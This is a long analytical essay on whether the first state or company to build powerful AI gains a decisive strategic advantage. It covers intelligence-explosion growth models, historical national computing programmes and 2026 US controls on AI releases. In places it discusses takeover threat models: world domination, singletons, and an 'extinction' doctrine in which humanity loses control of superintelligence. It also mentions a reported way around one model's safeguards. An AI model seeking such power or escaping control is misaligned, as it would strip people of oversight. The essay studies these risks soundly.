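# Does the first state or company to build a powerful AI system gain a decisive lead?

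## The argument and its premises

Many officials, company heads and analysts believe that the first state or company to build a very capable artificial intelligence (AI) system will gain a lead that nobody else can undo. They point out that AI research is itself intellectual work. An AI system able to do that work would help to design its own successors, so the first state or company to have one would improve its AI faster than everyone else. It could then use the better systems to make money or weapons. By the time rivals matched the original breakthrough, the leader would be too far ahead for them to catch up.

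Artificial general intelligence (AGI) means AI that can do most cognitive work about as well as skilled people. Superintelligence means AI far better than the best humans at nearly all cognitive work. Some people think AGI would give its first builder an unbeatable lead. Others think only superintelligence would, which assumes a good deal more.

### Six premises

Written out in full, the argument looks like this:

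1. Someone can build an AI system far more capable than any that exists today.
2. One state or company gets there clearly before the others.
3. Its lead then lasts, or grows.
4. The lead converts into economic or military power.
5. Rivals cannot copy the system, or stop its owner, in time.
6. The owner keeps control of the system and uses the advantage.

The conclusion follows only if all six premises are true. Suppose, for illustration, that someone gives each premise a probability of 80%, assuming the ones before it are true. The chance that all six are true is then 0.8^6, or about 26%. At 90% each, it is about 53%. So a person can think every premise likely and still think the conclusion improbable, though a 26% chance that one actor comes to dominate the world would be a large one to ignore.

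How large a lead the first actor needs depends on whether AI progress then accelerates. *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (Amadori, Behrens and colleagues, 2025) describes a version of the argument with an intelligence explosion, in which AI progress accelerates because AI systems do the research that improves AI systems. In that version, any gap can only grow, and even a small initial lead becomes insurmountable. If progress stays gradual, the leader has to start far ahead or find another way to compound its advantage. The essay *Decisive Economic Advantage* lists deployment data and reinvested AI income as ways to do this.

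Whether the first builder gains a decisive lead also depends on how much its productivity jumps. In an online discussion, *Superintelligence 7* (KatjaGrace, 2014), participants argued over how large a gain a small project would need. One estimate was that a team with a billion-dollar budget would have to become about 10,000 times more productive to outcompete the rest of the world. The AI researcher Paul Christiano replied that even this would leave the team with a modest share of world output, and that a 1,000-fold gain would leave it smaller than the world's militaries. A larger leader needs a smaller multiple. A firm that already spends $200 billion a year would need only a fiftyfold gain to reach the same scale as the billion-dollar team after its 10,000-fold gain. Christiano agreed that very fast change could give one actor a decisive lead, especially if it surprised most of the world.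 Without rapid change, he saw little reason to consider AI exceptional.

### Decisive, useful and temporary leads

A leader's time lead is how many months or years a follower needs to reach what the leader can do now. The capability gap is how much better the leader's systems are than the follower's at the same moment. If capability, on some suitable index, doubles every T months, a time lead of L months produces a capability gap of 2^(L/T). A six-month lead therefore makes the leader's systems about 1.4 times as capable as the follower's if the doubling time is a year, and 64 times as capable if it is a month. This is why Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI employee, thinks a lead of a few months could be decisive during an intelligence explosion. The formula doesn't measure how much advantage a 64-fold gap would give the leader outside the laboratory.

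The philosopher Nick Bostrom called the most extreme kind of lead a "decisive strategic advantage" in his 2014 book *Superintelligence*. In a 2025 post for the research group Convergence Analysis, Mateusz quotes a definition of the term as a level of technological and other advantages sufficient for its holder "to achieve complete world domination". The EA Forum's *Decisive strategic advantage* points out that a technology that would have conquered the world in the year 1000 might not do so today. Dominating a rival may also be much harder than destroying it, since a state that can ruin its rival but would be ruined in return does not dominate it.

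Most leads fall well short of being decisive. A useful advantage brings benefits such as bargaining power, faster growth or better odds in a war, but does not let the holder dictate terms. A temporary advantage may be very large, but it ends when others catch up.

Mateusz uses the American wars in Vietnam, Afghanistan and Iraq to illustrate that a much stronger side may still lack a decisive advantage. The United States was more powerful by every measure in these wars, yet failed to install or keep the government it wanted. A stranger example is North Sentinel, an island in the Bay of Bengal whose few inhabitants live with stone-age technology and have driven off every attempt at contact. Mateusz concedes that no industrial country has much to gain there, so the wars are better evidence. But they mainly show what the United States could achieve given the losses and harm it was willing to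 accept, and a state or company with powerful AI that was indifferent to casualties would need less of an advantage to prevail.

The American monopoly on the atomic bomb, which ended with the first Soviet test in 1949, is the natural test case for a temporary lead. One participant in KatjaGrace's discussion thought the United States could have dominated the world by bombing Soviet cities and quickly building more bombs. Another answered that the Soviet Union had already survived the loss of a huge part of its territory, army and industry in 1941 and 1942, and had decent air defences. We can't test which of them was right, but the United States did let a large temporary lead expire.

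If the United States had used it successfully, the result might have been a singleton. *What is a Singleton?* (Bostrom 2005) defines this as a world order with a single decision-making agency at the highest level, able to prevent any threat to its supremacy and to control the major features of its domain, including taxation and territory. Bostrom thought a decisive lead in AI could plausibly produce a singleton, because the leader could use its superiority to keep others from catching up. But a singleton need not come from conquest or be a tyranny, and a democratic world republic would also be one. Bostrom argues that a singleton could end arms races and solve other problems that independent states cannot. The danger is that a bad one would have no neighbours to overtake it, invade it or take in its emigrants.

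### From Good to the AI Action Plan

The argument's central mechanism comes from the British mathematician I. J. Good. *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (Good 1965) defines such a machine as one that can far surpass all the intellectual activities of any person, however clever. Designing machines is one of those activities, so the machine could design better ones, and an "intelligence explosion" would follow. Good also expected that if engineers could build a machine of ordinary human intellect, they could probably build an ultraintelligent one for about double the cost. He called the first such machine "the last invention that man need ever make", provided that it is docile enough to tell us how to keep it under control. People repeat the line more often than the condition.

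Three years earlier, in *The Social Implications of Artificial Intelligence* (1962), Good had considered what would happen if two rival powers built such machines at the same time. He wrote that there should eventually be only one of these "oracles", under the control of the United Nations, since several might come into conflict. He supposed that if America and Russia built the first two, the machines would decide to connect themselves into one, which he called a possible route to world government. He guessed the date would be 1978.

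The best-known statement in favour of racing comes from Russian president Vladimir Putin, who told students on 1 September 2017 that the leader in AI would become "the ruler of the world" (Meyer, 2017, *Vladimir Putin Says Whoever Leads in Artificial Intelligence Will Rule the World*). Writers quote this as an expression of ambition, but a fuller report, the Associated Press' *Vladimir Putin says the leader in artificial intelligence 'will be the ruler'* (2017), includes his next remark, that it would be "strongly undesirable if someone wins a monopolist position". He also promised that Russia would share its know-how with other nations, which was easy to promise because Russia was behind.

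Mateusz says the race argument gained its current prominence in 2024, mainly through two essays, Aschenbrenner's *Situational Awareness* and *Machines of Loving Grace* by Dario Amodei, the head of the AI company Anthropic. The US-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress, then recommended a "Manhattan Project-like program" to acquire AGI. The journalist Garrison Lovely objected that the commission cited no evidence for its claims that Beijing intends to use AGI to gain a decisive advantage.

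On 23 July 2025 the White House published its AI Action Plan. The government's *AI Action Plan* page describes the United States as "in a race to achieve global dominance" in AI, and says that whoever has the largest AI ecosystem will set global standards and gain broad economic and security benefits. The plan's introduction, as quoted in Asia Times, describes the benefits as economic and military, and compares the AI race to the space race.

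Despite the strong language, the prize described is fairly ordinary. Setting standards and reaping benefits are useful advantages, but neither means that the loser can never recover. The detailed measures also suggest that the administration doesn't expect a permanent winner. In the text reproduced in AGORA's *2025 AI Action Plan* (2025), it insists that America must have the most powerful AI systems in the world, but it also names slow adoption as the bottleneck. It encourages open-weight models, whose trained parameters anyone can download and run, though it leaves developers to decide whether to release them. A government that expected the first superintelligence to decide the contest permanently would have little reason to encourage companies to publish models that its rivals could copy.

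### One set of premises, two conclusions

Mateusz separates the American case for racing into four claims. The first is that it is possible to build an AI that would give a superpower a decisive strategic advantage. The second is that it would be good for the United States to have that advantage first. The third is that the United States can build such an AI in present circumstances, soon enough to justify the investment. The fourth is that trying to build it remains the country's best bet even after its rivals react. Advocates mostly argue about the fourth claim and take the other three for granted.

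If the first superintelligence would give its owner control of the world, one conclusion is that a decent government must build it before a worse one does. Advocates of this view usually add that China will race whatever the United States chooses. Another conclusion is that nobody should be allowed to try. If both governments believe the winner will control the world, both have reason to skimp on safety, and the one that is losing has reason to attack before it is too late. According to Mateusz, *The Manhattan Trap*, by Corin Katzke and Gideon Futerman, argues that the dangers of the race follow from the same two assumptions that motivate it: that superintelligence gives the first state a decisive military advantage, and that states are rational and know this.

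So the two camps can agree about how large an advantage a powerful AI system could give. They disagree about whether a rival would keep to an agreement, and about whether the winner could control what it had built. The physicist Max Tegmark, whom Mateusz quotes, calls the contest a "suicide race", in which both sides lose massively if either one finishes. If Tegmark is right, each government mainly needs to convince the other that it sees the danger too. If the winner would stay in control, a side could gain a great deal by cheating on an agreement, so each will want ways to verify that the others are complying.

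Mateusz also argues against racing for people who doubt the premises. If no decisive lead is within reach, the race could leave two heavily armed powers in something like the Cold War. It could also give the United States a useful lead that it would be unwilling to turn into an attack, judging by its restraint towards Moscow in the 1950s and Pyongyang in the early 2000s. Mateusz argues that the race would have been pointless in either case. I think this is too quick, because it overlooks a reason many people want to race, which is that a state may seek the lead to deny it to somebody else.

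Whether that motive is sound depends on what the rival wants. Mateusz found that the Chinese leadership, as of early 2025, was mostly interested in specific applications of AI and had stated no clear view on seeking a decisive advantage. Public statements are weak evidence of a government's private plans, but these leave open the possibility that an American crash programme, meant to win a race with China, would start one.

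### Three doctrines

Amadori and colleagues sort expert opinion into three doctrines that differ in their premises. The four writers work at ControlAI, a campaign group, and Conjecture, an AI company, and favour international coordination.

| Doctrine | Position on the argument | Who holds it |
|---|---|---|
| Dominance | The first actor to build superintelligence controls it and gains overwhelming power over all others | Leopold Aschenbrenner; Dario Amodei in some writings |
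| Extinction | Superintelligence would be that powerful, but humanity would lose control of it | Eliezer Yudkowsky, Connor Leahy, Roman Yampolskiy |
| Replacement | AI takes over much human work, but no lead in it lets one actor prevail over all others | Yann LeCun, Andrew Ng, Marc Andreessen; Sam Altman and Amodei in some essays |

People in the dominance and extinction camps largely agree on how fast AI will advance and how powerful it will become. They disagree about whether anyone will learn to control a superintelligence in time. Those who see AI as a more ordinary technology disagree among themselves about speed. LeCun and Ng put AGI years or decades away, while Altman and Amodei expect dramatic progress soon but have written essays in which states and markets survive it.

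Amodei appears under every heading. He has written that democracies might turn a temporary lead into a durable one, but he has also put the chance of a civilisation-scale catastrophe, including one caused by misuse, at 10% to 25%. Amadori and colleagues acknowledge that many experts hedge in this way. Their evidence is a collection of quotations, so it doesn't show how many experts hold each view. The scheme also has no obvious category for someone who expects controllable superintelligence but thinks several states will reach it within months of one another.

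In December 2026, three American companies, Anthropic, OpenAI and Google, offer the strongest public models, and the leading laboratories have stronger unreleased ones. The best open-weight models are Chinese.

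## Bringing a nation's talent, data and computing power into one AI system

Anthropic, OpenAI and Google compete for the same researchers and chips, and each keeps its best methods from the other two. If a nation pooled its resources, one organisation would direct the leading researchers, the most useful data, the compute and the electricity to run it, and would keep the results secret. If this worked, it would support the argument's second premise, that one actor builds a very capable system clearly before the others.

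### What pooling adds and what it costs

The gain from pooling compute is the easiest to estimate. Suppose a merger lets one project use k times as much compute for a training run as any single laboratory could, and that the largest runs normally grow by a factor of g each year. The merged project then has as much compute as a single laboratory would have ln k / ln g years later. If five equal laboratories merge and runs normally grow fourfold a year, the gain is about 14 months. The merger happens only once, and afterwards the project's compute grows no faster than anyone else's, so the lead stays at about 14 months unless something else widens it.

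Researchers in a merged project would also stop rediscovering one another's methods, and might achieve more than they could separately. In *Superintelligence*, Bostrom defines a collective superintelligence as a system of many smaller intellects whose combined performance, across many general fields, far exceeds that of any existing cognitive system. Companies and scientific communities are much weaker systems of the same kind. A group becomes more capable if it gains members, if its members improve, or if they find better ways to communicate and divide the work. Bostrom counts better networks and organisations as one of five routes to superintelligence, alongside AI, brain emulation, biological enhancement and brain-computer interfaces.

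His account also suggests that groups do best on problems that split into parts, which people can solve at the same time and check separately. Ten thousand engineers can build a data centre faster than a hundred, but they may be no quicker to think of a better training method. AI makes it easier to enlarge the group, because a project can use compute to run more copies of a model, but those copies are likely to share the same blind spots.

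The main drawback of pooling is that a country tries fewer independent approaches. If five laboratories each have an independent 20% chance of finding the right approach, the chance that at least one succeeds is 1 − 0.8^5, or 67%. A merged project that followed a single approach would need a 67% chance of success to match that.

A merged project can still pursue several approaches at once. The Manhattan Project, which built the American atomic bomb for about $2 billion, tried several ways of enriching uranium and also made plutonium. In 1944 its physicists found that their gun-type design would not work with reactor-made plutonium, and the Los Alamos laboratory reorganised itself around a different design. The measurements were hard to dispute, but when the evidence is less clear, the head of a merged project can hold on to a mistaken idea for years because no competitor exists to prove it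 wrong.

A government can guard its secrets better at one site than at five, but a spy who gets into that site can steal them all. Klaus Fuchs, a physicist at Los Alamos, gave the Soviet Union a detailed description of the plutonium bomb, and the first Soviet bomb was close to a copy.

### Soviet and Japanese attempts

Two earlier plans for national computing projects alarmed people in Washington, and the second led the United States and Britain to start their own programmes.

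| Programme | Money | Aim | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| OGAS, Soviet Union, proposed 1962 | At least 20 billion rubles requested | A computer network to manage the planned economy | No national network; only local systems |
| Fifth Generation, Japan, 1982–92 | About ¥54 billion, roughly $400 million | Parallel computers that reason with logic and understand language | Working prototypes, little commercial use |
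| Strategic Computing, United States, 1983–93 | About $1 billion | Machine intelligence for the armed forces, including a driverless vehicle | Progress in parallel computing, but no general machine intelligence |
| Alvey, Britain, from 1983 | £350 million, of which the government paid £200 million | Joint research on chips, software and knowledge-based systems | Closer ties between universities and firms, but no British lead |

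The Soviet computer scientist Viktor Glushkov wanted a computing centre in Moscow to exchange data with up to 200 regional centres and 20,000 terminals across the economy. CIRSD's *The Soviet InterNyet* explains that the state would still have planned the economy instead of relying on market prices, but would have used computer models to make decisions faster. Arthur Schlesinger Jr, an adviser to President Kennedy, warned in 1962 that an all-out Soviet commitment to cybernetics would give the USSR a "tremendous advantage" in production technology.

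New East Digital Archive puts the cost of the network at 20 billion rubles, about $22 billion at the official exchange rate of 1970, and its staff at 300,000 operators. Other accounts give a cost of 100 billion rubles. Glushkov expected a fivefold return, so the 100 billion figure may be the expected return on 20 billion rubles rather than the cost.

Glushkov took his request to the Politburo on 1 October 1970, but neither Leonid Brezhnev, the party leader, nor Alexei Kosygin, the premier, was there. According to the Danny Reviews article on Benjamin Peters's history of the project, *How Not to Network a Nation*, the meeting left OGAS "neither fully rejected nor approved". The finance minister saw the project as a threat to his ministry because a rival agency, the Central Statistical Administration, was in charge of it. In 1971 the party congress endorsed only local systems. An earlier plan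 for a national network had failed in 1959, partly because the military did not want to share information with civilian planners.

The Americans launched their own network, ARPANET, in 1969, and it grew into the internet. Peters, in *How Not to Network a Nation*, credits ARPANET's success to well-managed state subsidies and collaborative research. This reverses the usual picture of the two countries, since Soviet officials competed like rival firms despite their command economy. Nobody built OGAS, so its history can't show whether a pooled system would have given Moscow a lead. It does suggest that a national AI project would meet resistance at home, because any ministry or company that hands over its data and machines also gives up some of its power.

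Japan got much further. In 1982 its Ministry of International Trade and Industry set up ICOT, a research institute in Tokyo, and the country's main computer makers lent it engineers. The name "fifth generation" distinguished the project's machines from four earlier generations of hardware, which ran from vacuum tubes to densely packed chips. Programmers would write down human knowledge as logical statements, and many processors working in parallel would draw conclusions from them.

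In their 1983 book *The Fifth Generation*, the Stanford computer scientist Edward Feigenbaum and the writer Pamela McCorduck argued that knowledge was becoming the main source of national wealth, and that Japan could dominate the computer industry by building the machines that processed it. They warned that the United States might become the first great post-industrial agrarian society unless it responded with a national effort. Governments took the threat seriously, although Feigenbaum, a pioneer of expert systems (programs that apply rules taken from human specialists), had a professional interest in more funding for the field.

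The Pentagon's research agency, DARPA, started the Strategic Computing programme. American computer and chip firms set up a joint research company, MCC, and in 1984 Congress relaxed antitrust law to make joint research easier. Britain's Alvey programme similarly brought firms and universities together. In 1990 the Japanese company Fujitsu bought 80% of ICL, Britain's largest computer maker and one of Alvey's main industrial participants.

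ICOT's engineers met some of their technical goals. By 1992 they had a prototype with 512 processors, and their parallel machines could perform more than 100 million logical inferences a second. But few people wanted such machines by then, because ordinary processors had improved so quickly that cheap general-purpose computers could do most of the same work. The project's approach to AI was also a poor choice. Writing knowledge down by hand was slow and the resulting programs broke easily, while the big advances of later decades came from systems that learn from data. The project was also small. Japan spent about $400 million on it over ten years, while IBM was spending several billion dollars a year on research and development by the late 1980s.

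ICOT also published its results, welcomed foreign researchers and gave its software away. More secrecy might have kept its methods from rivals for longer, but the methods were not worth much to them. Today's laboratories already sell products based on their approach on a huge scale, so they have far better evidence that it works than ICOT had for its own. A merged AI project would therefore be less risky than the Fifth Generation was, at least until progress required a different approach.

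In *The Logic of Strategic Assets*, Ding and Dafoe (2021) studied the technological rivalry between the United States and Japan and found that American officials consistently misjudged which assets were strategic. They propose a formula that multiplies three factors: how important the asset is to the economy or the armed forces, how much firms and military branches would neglect it if left alone, and how much one country gains from it at another's expense. Because the factors multiply, a very important technology may still score low if companies are already investing enough in it.

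### Who holds the resources now

Private companies are investing far more in AI than the American government is. Adam Segal reports in *The AI Balance of Power* that Washington spent roughly $3.3 billion on non-defence AI research and development in the 2025 fiscal year, while private investment in American AI exceeded $109 billion in 2024. By Ding and Dafoe's test, a lack of private money is a weak reason for a state project. Security is a better reason. If a foreign intelligence service stole a leading model, much of the damage would fall on the country rather than the company, so the company has too little incentive to pay for protection.

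In 2024 the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission called for a new Manhattan Project for AI, but its proposal was less drastic than the name suggests. It wanted Congress to fund leading AI, cloud and data-centre companies through multi-year contracts, and the defence secretary to give AI the government's highest priority rating for supplies. The measures did not require the companies to merge or hand over their models. By contrast, in the original Manhattan Project the government owned the bomb factories, even where private contractors ran them, and was the only customer.

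Nationalisation would also be expensive. *Anthropic disables Fable and Mythos AI models* (Kahn, 2026) reports that a funding round before Anthropic's stock-market listing valued that company alone at $965 billion, nearly 300 times the federal research figure. A government could seize a company or force it to cooperate without paying the market price, but the company's researchers could still resign.

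President Trump also invoked the Manhattan Project when he launched the Genesis Mission by executive order on 24 November 2025. The order directs the Department of Energy to link its national laboratories' supercomputers with the government's large scientific datasets. Researchers are to use this platform to train scientific models and build AI agents that test hypotheses and automate experiments. The order gave the department 270 days to demonstrate a first version on at least one scientific problem, and the department hopes to double the productivity of American research within a decade. The mission pools data and public computers, some of which no company could match, but it leaves the race to AGI to private laboratories and draws on their technology.

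Governments with fewer resources mostly want to avoid depending on others. *AI Sovereignty* (Clancy and Naugle, 2026) defines the term as the extent to which a nation independently controls its AI technologies. Clancy and Naugle propose measuring it partly by dividing the compute a country controls by all the compute it uses. A country could score 100% on that measure and still be weak, so they count its total compute and advanced models separately, as national power. In their model, a country with plenty of chips but too little electricity or water can't use all its chips, and shortages take years to fix. A rival can also target these resources, and Clancy and Naugle cite Iran's drone attacks on data centres.

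Segal doubts that most of these countries can catch up if the best models continue to need enormous amounts of capital, energy and compute. By comparison, *Artificial Intelligence for Collective Intelligence* (Bullock, Ajmeri and colleagues, 2024) puts the British government's national AI research investments between 2022 and 2024 at about £1 billion. The Labour government that took office in 2024 withdrew the half meant for computing hardware at universities. Sovereign programmes are unlikely to produce the first superintelligence, but they may still be useful, because a country can run and adapt models that others have published, and may gain more from using AI widely than from training the best system.

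Much of China's best AI comes from competing private firms, such as DeepSeek, Moonshot and Alibaba, even though China might seem the country best able to pool its resources. It has had a national AI plan since 2017, and Segal describes its policy of military-civil fusion, which speeds the flow of technologies with both civilian and military uses to the armed forces. The state influences the firms through funding, regulation and access to chips, and in 2025 it discouraged them from buying some Nvidia chips, but it has not merged them. Several have made their best models open-weight, which lets other Chinese firms build on their discoveries without central direction. Foreigners can use them too.

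Segal reports that the United States had about 75% of the computing performance of the world's AI chip clusters in May 2025, and China about 15%. Segal also reports that China trains nearly half of the world's top AI researchers, though the most talented tend to go to the United States. An American project that pooled these resources would therefore start with far more compute than a Chinese one, but would depend heavily on researchers born in China.

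### How far Washington controls companies it does not own

A government may not need to own a laboratory if it can tell the laboratory what to do. The United States tested this in June 2026.

On 2 June Trump signed Executive Order 14409, which set up a voluntary system for the government to examine the most capable models before their release. According to Lawfare, the White House had invited technology executives to a signing ceremony for an earlier version but cancelled it hours beforehand, reportedly after calls from David Sacks, Trump's former AI adviser, and other industry leaders. The order Trump signed 12 days later cut the government's early access from 90 days to 30. The director of the National Security Agency decides which models qualify, according to IAPS, an AI policy think tank.

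Ten days after the signing, the Commerce Department imposed mandatory export controls on Anthropic's two newest models: Mythos 5, which has powerful hacking abilities, and Fable 5, a version with safeguards meant to keep users from reaching those abilities. Anthropic received the order at 5:21 pm on 12 June, according to its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026). The order barred all foreign nationals, including those employed by Anthropic, from using either model inside or outside the United States. To be sure of complying, the company switched both models off for all its customers that night.

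Officials had learned of a way around Fable's safeguards. Anthropic replied that the technique was narrow, had exposed only minor, known flaws, and worked no better than asking other public models. It accepted that the government should be able to block unsafe releases, but wanted a process set out in law. Few people outside the government can judge who was right about the danger, because the letter gave no details. Anthropic thought the order was mistaken but obeyed it within hours.

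The government restored access to the models in stages. *Fable's Return and Fallout* reports that selected public bodies could use Mythos again from 26 June. The government withdrew the controls on 30 June, after Anthropic had added safeguards against a risk that Amazon researchers had identified. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick then announced, in a statement quoted in Fox Business' *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions*, that "a license is no longer required" to export the models, as it had been for the previous 18 days.

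On 26 June, OpenAI released GPT-5.6 only to a small group of partners because the government had asked it to, though it had not been ordered to do so. RANE's *From Laissez Faire to Licensing* (2026) quotes the company as saying that such a process should not become "the long-term default". OpenAI released the model generally only after the administration approved it in July.

Adam Conner, of the left-leaning Center for American Progress, argues in *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* that these steps add up to a licensing system that Congress never approved. He points out that the June order disclaims any mandatory licensing or clearance, but that in practice the administration now decides what standards a model must meet, who may use it early and when the public gets it. Conner thinks the action against Mythos may have been legitimate and that another administration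 might have done the same. He objects to the secrecy, which would let a president favour allies or punish enemies. The Foundation for American Innovation, a think tank on the political right, published a similar diagnosis in June in *What Should Be Done* (2026).

The rules were still secret in the autumn. The advocacy group Protect Democracy sued to obtain them (Allen, 2026, *Uncovering the Trump administration's secret rules for AI model release*). Conner (2026) returned to the subject in Lawfare in October, in *The Many Open Questions*, but still could not establish which models the system covered, or whether companies in it could share their models with foreign governments. "De facto licensing" is a fair description of what happened to Anthropic and OpenAI in June, but two cases don't show how the government will treat the next model, or whether a court would uphold a refusal.

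Washington used a veto, which is much less power than pooling requires. Officials stopped Anthropic from distributing two models, but they did not take its chips, choose its next training run or make it share methods with OpenAI. An earlier dispute showed how hard it can be to get more. The Pentagon wanted the right to use Anthropic's models for any lawful purpose, and Anthropic sought exceptions for autonomous weapons and mass domestic surveillance. Kahn reports that when the company refused the terms, Trump told federal agencies to stop using its models, and in March the Pentagon declared it a "supply chain risk". Anthropic went to court. Segal notes that the armed forces were using its Claude model in operations against Iran at the time. The government could hurt the company, but not without some harm to itself, and it had not obtained the terms it wanted.

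The veto also works best on models that a company keeps on its own computers. In *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models*, Khawam (2026) observes that developers lose control of a model once they publish its weights, so a government that wants to restrict it has to act before then or restrict something else.

Using the veto may drive away the talent that a national project would need. The June order barred some of Anthropic's staff from using models the company had built. Kahn quotes Gary Marcus, a frequent critic of the AI industry, who predicted that the order would persuade many Chinese-born researchers at American laboratories to return to China.

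## How AI that speeds up AI research could widen a lead

A laboratory that loses researchers can give some of their work to its own models. The more it does this, the more each advance depends on the one before, which is the loop that I. J. Good described in 1965. Human or AI researchers think of a change to how a model learns, write the code, test it on small models and keep the change if it helps. After some months, the laboratory trains a large model with all the changes it kept and uses copies of that model in the next round. If the new model is better at any of these tasks, the next round goes faster or finds more improvements.

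The number of AI copies doing research matters as well as their quality. Training a model takes far more compute than running it, so a laboratory with enough compute to train an AGI can also run a great many copies of it. The blog Astral Codex Ten reproduces an estimate by Tom Davidson, a researcher who builds economic models of how AI could speed up AI research. Davidson supposed that training an AGI takes 10^32 operations over four months, and that its owner then gives a tenth of that computing power to research. If each copy needs 10^16 operations a second, about 100 million can work at once. Davidson guessed that doubling the efficiency of AI software would by then take 4 million researcher-years, a hundred times what it took when he wrote. The copies could do that work in about two weeks, though Davidson allowed about a month. The estimate assumes that 100 million researchers can work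 at once without duplicating one another's ideas or waiting for chips.

### The growth equation

Economists who study research often use an equation of this form:

dA/dt = k·A^φ·R^λ

Here A is the capability of the AI software, R is the amount of research effort going into it, and k is a constant. The exponent λ measures how much adding effort speeds up progress. If λ is 1, twice as many researchers make progress twice as fast; if it is 0.5, they make progress only 1.4 times as fast, because they duplicate work or wait for one another. The exponent φ measures how past progress affects future progress. It is positive if old discoveries make new ones easier, and negative if most of the easy ideas have already been found.

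While people do the research, R grows only as fast as laboratories can hire. Once AI does it, R grows with A. Setting R = cA, where c is another constant, gives

dA/dt = k·c^λ·A^(λ+φ)

and dividing both sides by A gives the growth rate, k·c^λ·A^(λ+φ−1). If λ + φ is greater than 1, the growth rate rises as the AI improves, which is an intelligence explosion. If the sum is exactly 1, capability grows at a steady percentage. If it is less than 1, growth slows down even though AI is doing all the research.

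Acceleration can still be slow. If λ = 0.7, φ = 0.5 and the first doubling of capability takes a year, each later doubling takes 13% less time than the one before. The doubling time falls to six months only after nearly four years and a 32-fold improvement. The equation gives infinite capability in under eight years, which is impossible, so some limit has to stop the process first.

### Estimates of research returns

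Forethought, the research group where Davidson works, combines the two exponents into one number, r, the returns to software research. Davidson (2026), in *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?*, gives a common estimate of r, which is the growth rate of algorithmic efficiency divided by the growth rate of inputs to AI research. In the equation above, steady progress requires A^(φ−1)·R^λ to stay constant, so this ratio equals λ/(1−φ). As long as φ is below 1, r is greater than 1 exactly when λ + φ is greater than 1. The example with exponents of 0.7 and 0.5 has an r of 1.4, so each doubling of research input eventually yields 1.4 doublings of software efficiency.

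Davidson and Houlden (2025), in *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?*, use values of r from 0.4 to 3.6, with a central value of about 1.2. At the bottom of that range the feedback loop soon dies out, and at the top it is explosive. Their model also depends on how much research speeds up when AI first takes it over, and on how far software can improve before it reaches physical or mathematical limits. They estimate about a 60% chance that full automation of AI research would compress more than three years of progress into less than one, and about a 20% chance that it would compress more than ten years into less than one. Both figures assume that AI can already do all the research, so they are not forecasts of when an explosion will happen. Eth and Davidson (2025), in *Will AI R&D Automation cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?*, similarly conclude that feedback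 could overcome diminishing returns.

A central value of 1.2 leaves little room for error. One likely source of error, which Davidson discusses, is that some methods help large models much more than small ones. In an invented example, a new design makes training 1.1 times as efficient in a small run but 4 times as efficient in a run 100,000 times larger. Laboratories have been enlarging their training runs every year, so part of the apparent improvement in software comes from having more chips to use it on. In an explosion driven by software alone, the supply of chips would barely change, so this gain would disappear.

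Davidson proposes testing each year's methods with the previous year's compute. In a second invented example, this reduces one year's efficiency gain from about 3.3 times to 2.5 times. Davidson expects the real correction to be small, because companies probably measure progress every few months. But if the central estimate of r had an error as large as the example's, correcting it would lower r from 1.2 to about 0.9, and there would be no explosion. Davidson wants companies to publish the measurements needed to settle this.

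### One lead, very different gaps

Suppose two rivals follow the same path, six months apart. The leader is then 2^(6/T) times as capable as the other, where T is the number of months capability takes to double.

| Time for capability to double | Leader's advantage with a six-month lead |
|---|---|
| 2 years | 1.2 times |
| 1 year | 1.4 times |
| 6 months | 2 times |
| 3 months | 4 times |
| 1 month | 64 times |

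An intelligence explosion therefore widens the capability gap without lengthening the time lead, and the gap may later close again. Suppose the leader's doubling time suddenly drops from a year to a month and stays there for a year, until the software reaches its limit. The follower goes through the same change six months later. The gap grows from a factor of 1.4 to a factor of 64 over the first six months and stays there for the next six. The leader then stops improving, and the follower catches up within another six months. To gain a permanent advantage, the leader would have to use its superior systems during those eighteen months, for example to disable the follower's project or take control of the chip supply.

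The time lead grows if the follower advances more slowly than the leader did. A follower with fewer chips might need two years to make the progress that the leader made in one, which adds a year to the lead. The lead shrinks if the follower can copy or steal what the leader has found. Releasing the best model also helps the follower, because its researchers can then use that model in their own work. A leader that wants to widen its lead therefore has a reason to keep its strongest research model to itself.

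### Chips, training runs and harder problems

Researchers need compute to test their ideas. *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration* (Tadepalli, 2026) uses a model by Ryan Greenblatt in which software progress is proportional to labour^0.55 × compute^0.45. If a laboratory gets ten times as much labour from AI but no more chips, its progress speeds up only 3.5 times. With a hundred times as much labour and the same chips, it speeds up about 13 times.

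With the supply of chips fixed, research effort rises with A^0.55 instead of A, so the growth equation's condition for an explosion becomes 0.55λ + φ > 1. The earlier example, with λ = 0.7 and φ = 0.5, no longer meets this condition, because the sum is 0.885. Each doubling takes about 8% longer than the last, and the follower's disadvantage slowly shrinks from 1.4.

A stricter model limits how much extra labour can speed up research. According to Astral Codex Ten, Davidson's 2023 model had a parameter, ρ, for how badly a shortage of one input holds back the others, and he set it at −0.5 by analogy with other parts of the economy. If labour and compute carry equal weight, even unlimited labour can't make research more than four times as fast on the same chips. Without more hardware, a doubling time of a year could then fall to three months at best, and a six-month lead could amount to at most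 two doublings, or a factor of four.

One way around the shortage is to reduce the compute each experiment needs. Better algorithms have done this in the past, as *Will AI R&D automation cause a software intelligence explosion?* points out, so the same chips could run more and more experiments. If the compute needed per experiment fell as fast as the AI improved, the original condition would apply again. However, tests on small models may miss methods that work only at a large scale.

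Training time limits how many generations of AI a leader can build during its lead. Eth and Davidson note that training a system from scratch takes months. If each generation needs three months, a laboratory with a six-month lead is two generations ahead, and each generation would have to be eight times as capable as the last to produce a 64-fold gap. More efficient algorithms could shorten the runs. Laboratories can also improve a model without starting again through reinforcement learning, in which the model practises on problems and learns from its successes. For example, Radar Digital's *Anthropic compares Claude training with OpenAI's* (2026) reports that three successive versions of Claude Sonnet were almost equally good at predicting text after the first stage of training, but scored 130, 133 and 140 on Anthropic's index of general capability once training was complete.

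Progress also slows because problems get harder. If r is below 1, each doubling takes longer than the last, and once a doubling takes two years, a six-month lead puts the leader ahead by a factor of 1.2. Harder problems and long training runs slow everyone down. A shortage of compute does more to protect the leader if the leader has most of the chips, because its rival can then run fewer experiments, even if its AI researchers are equally good.

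### How much research AI did in 2026

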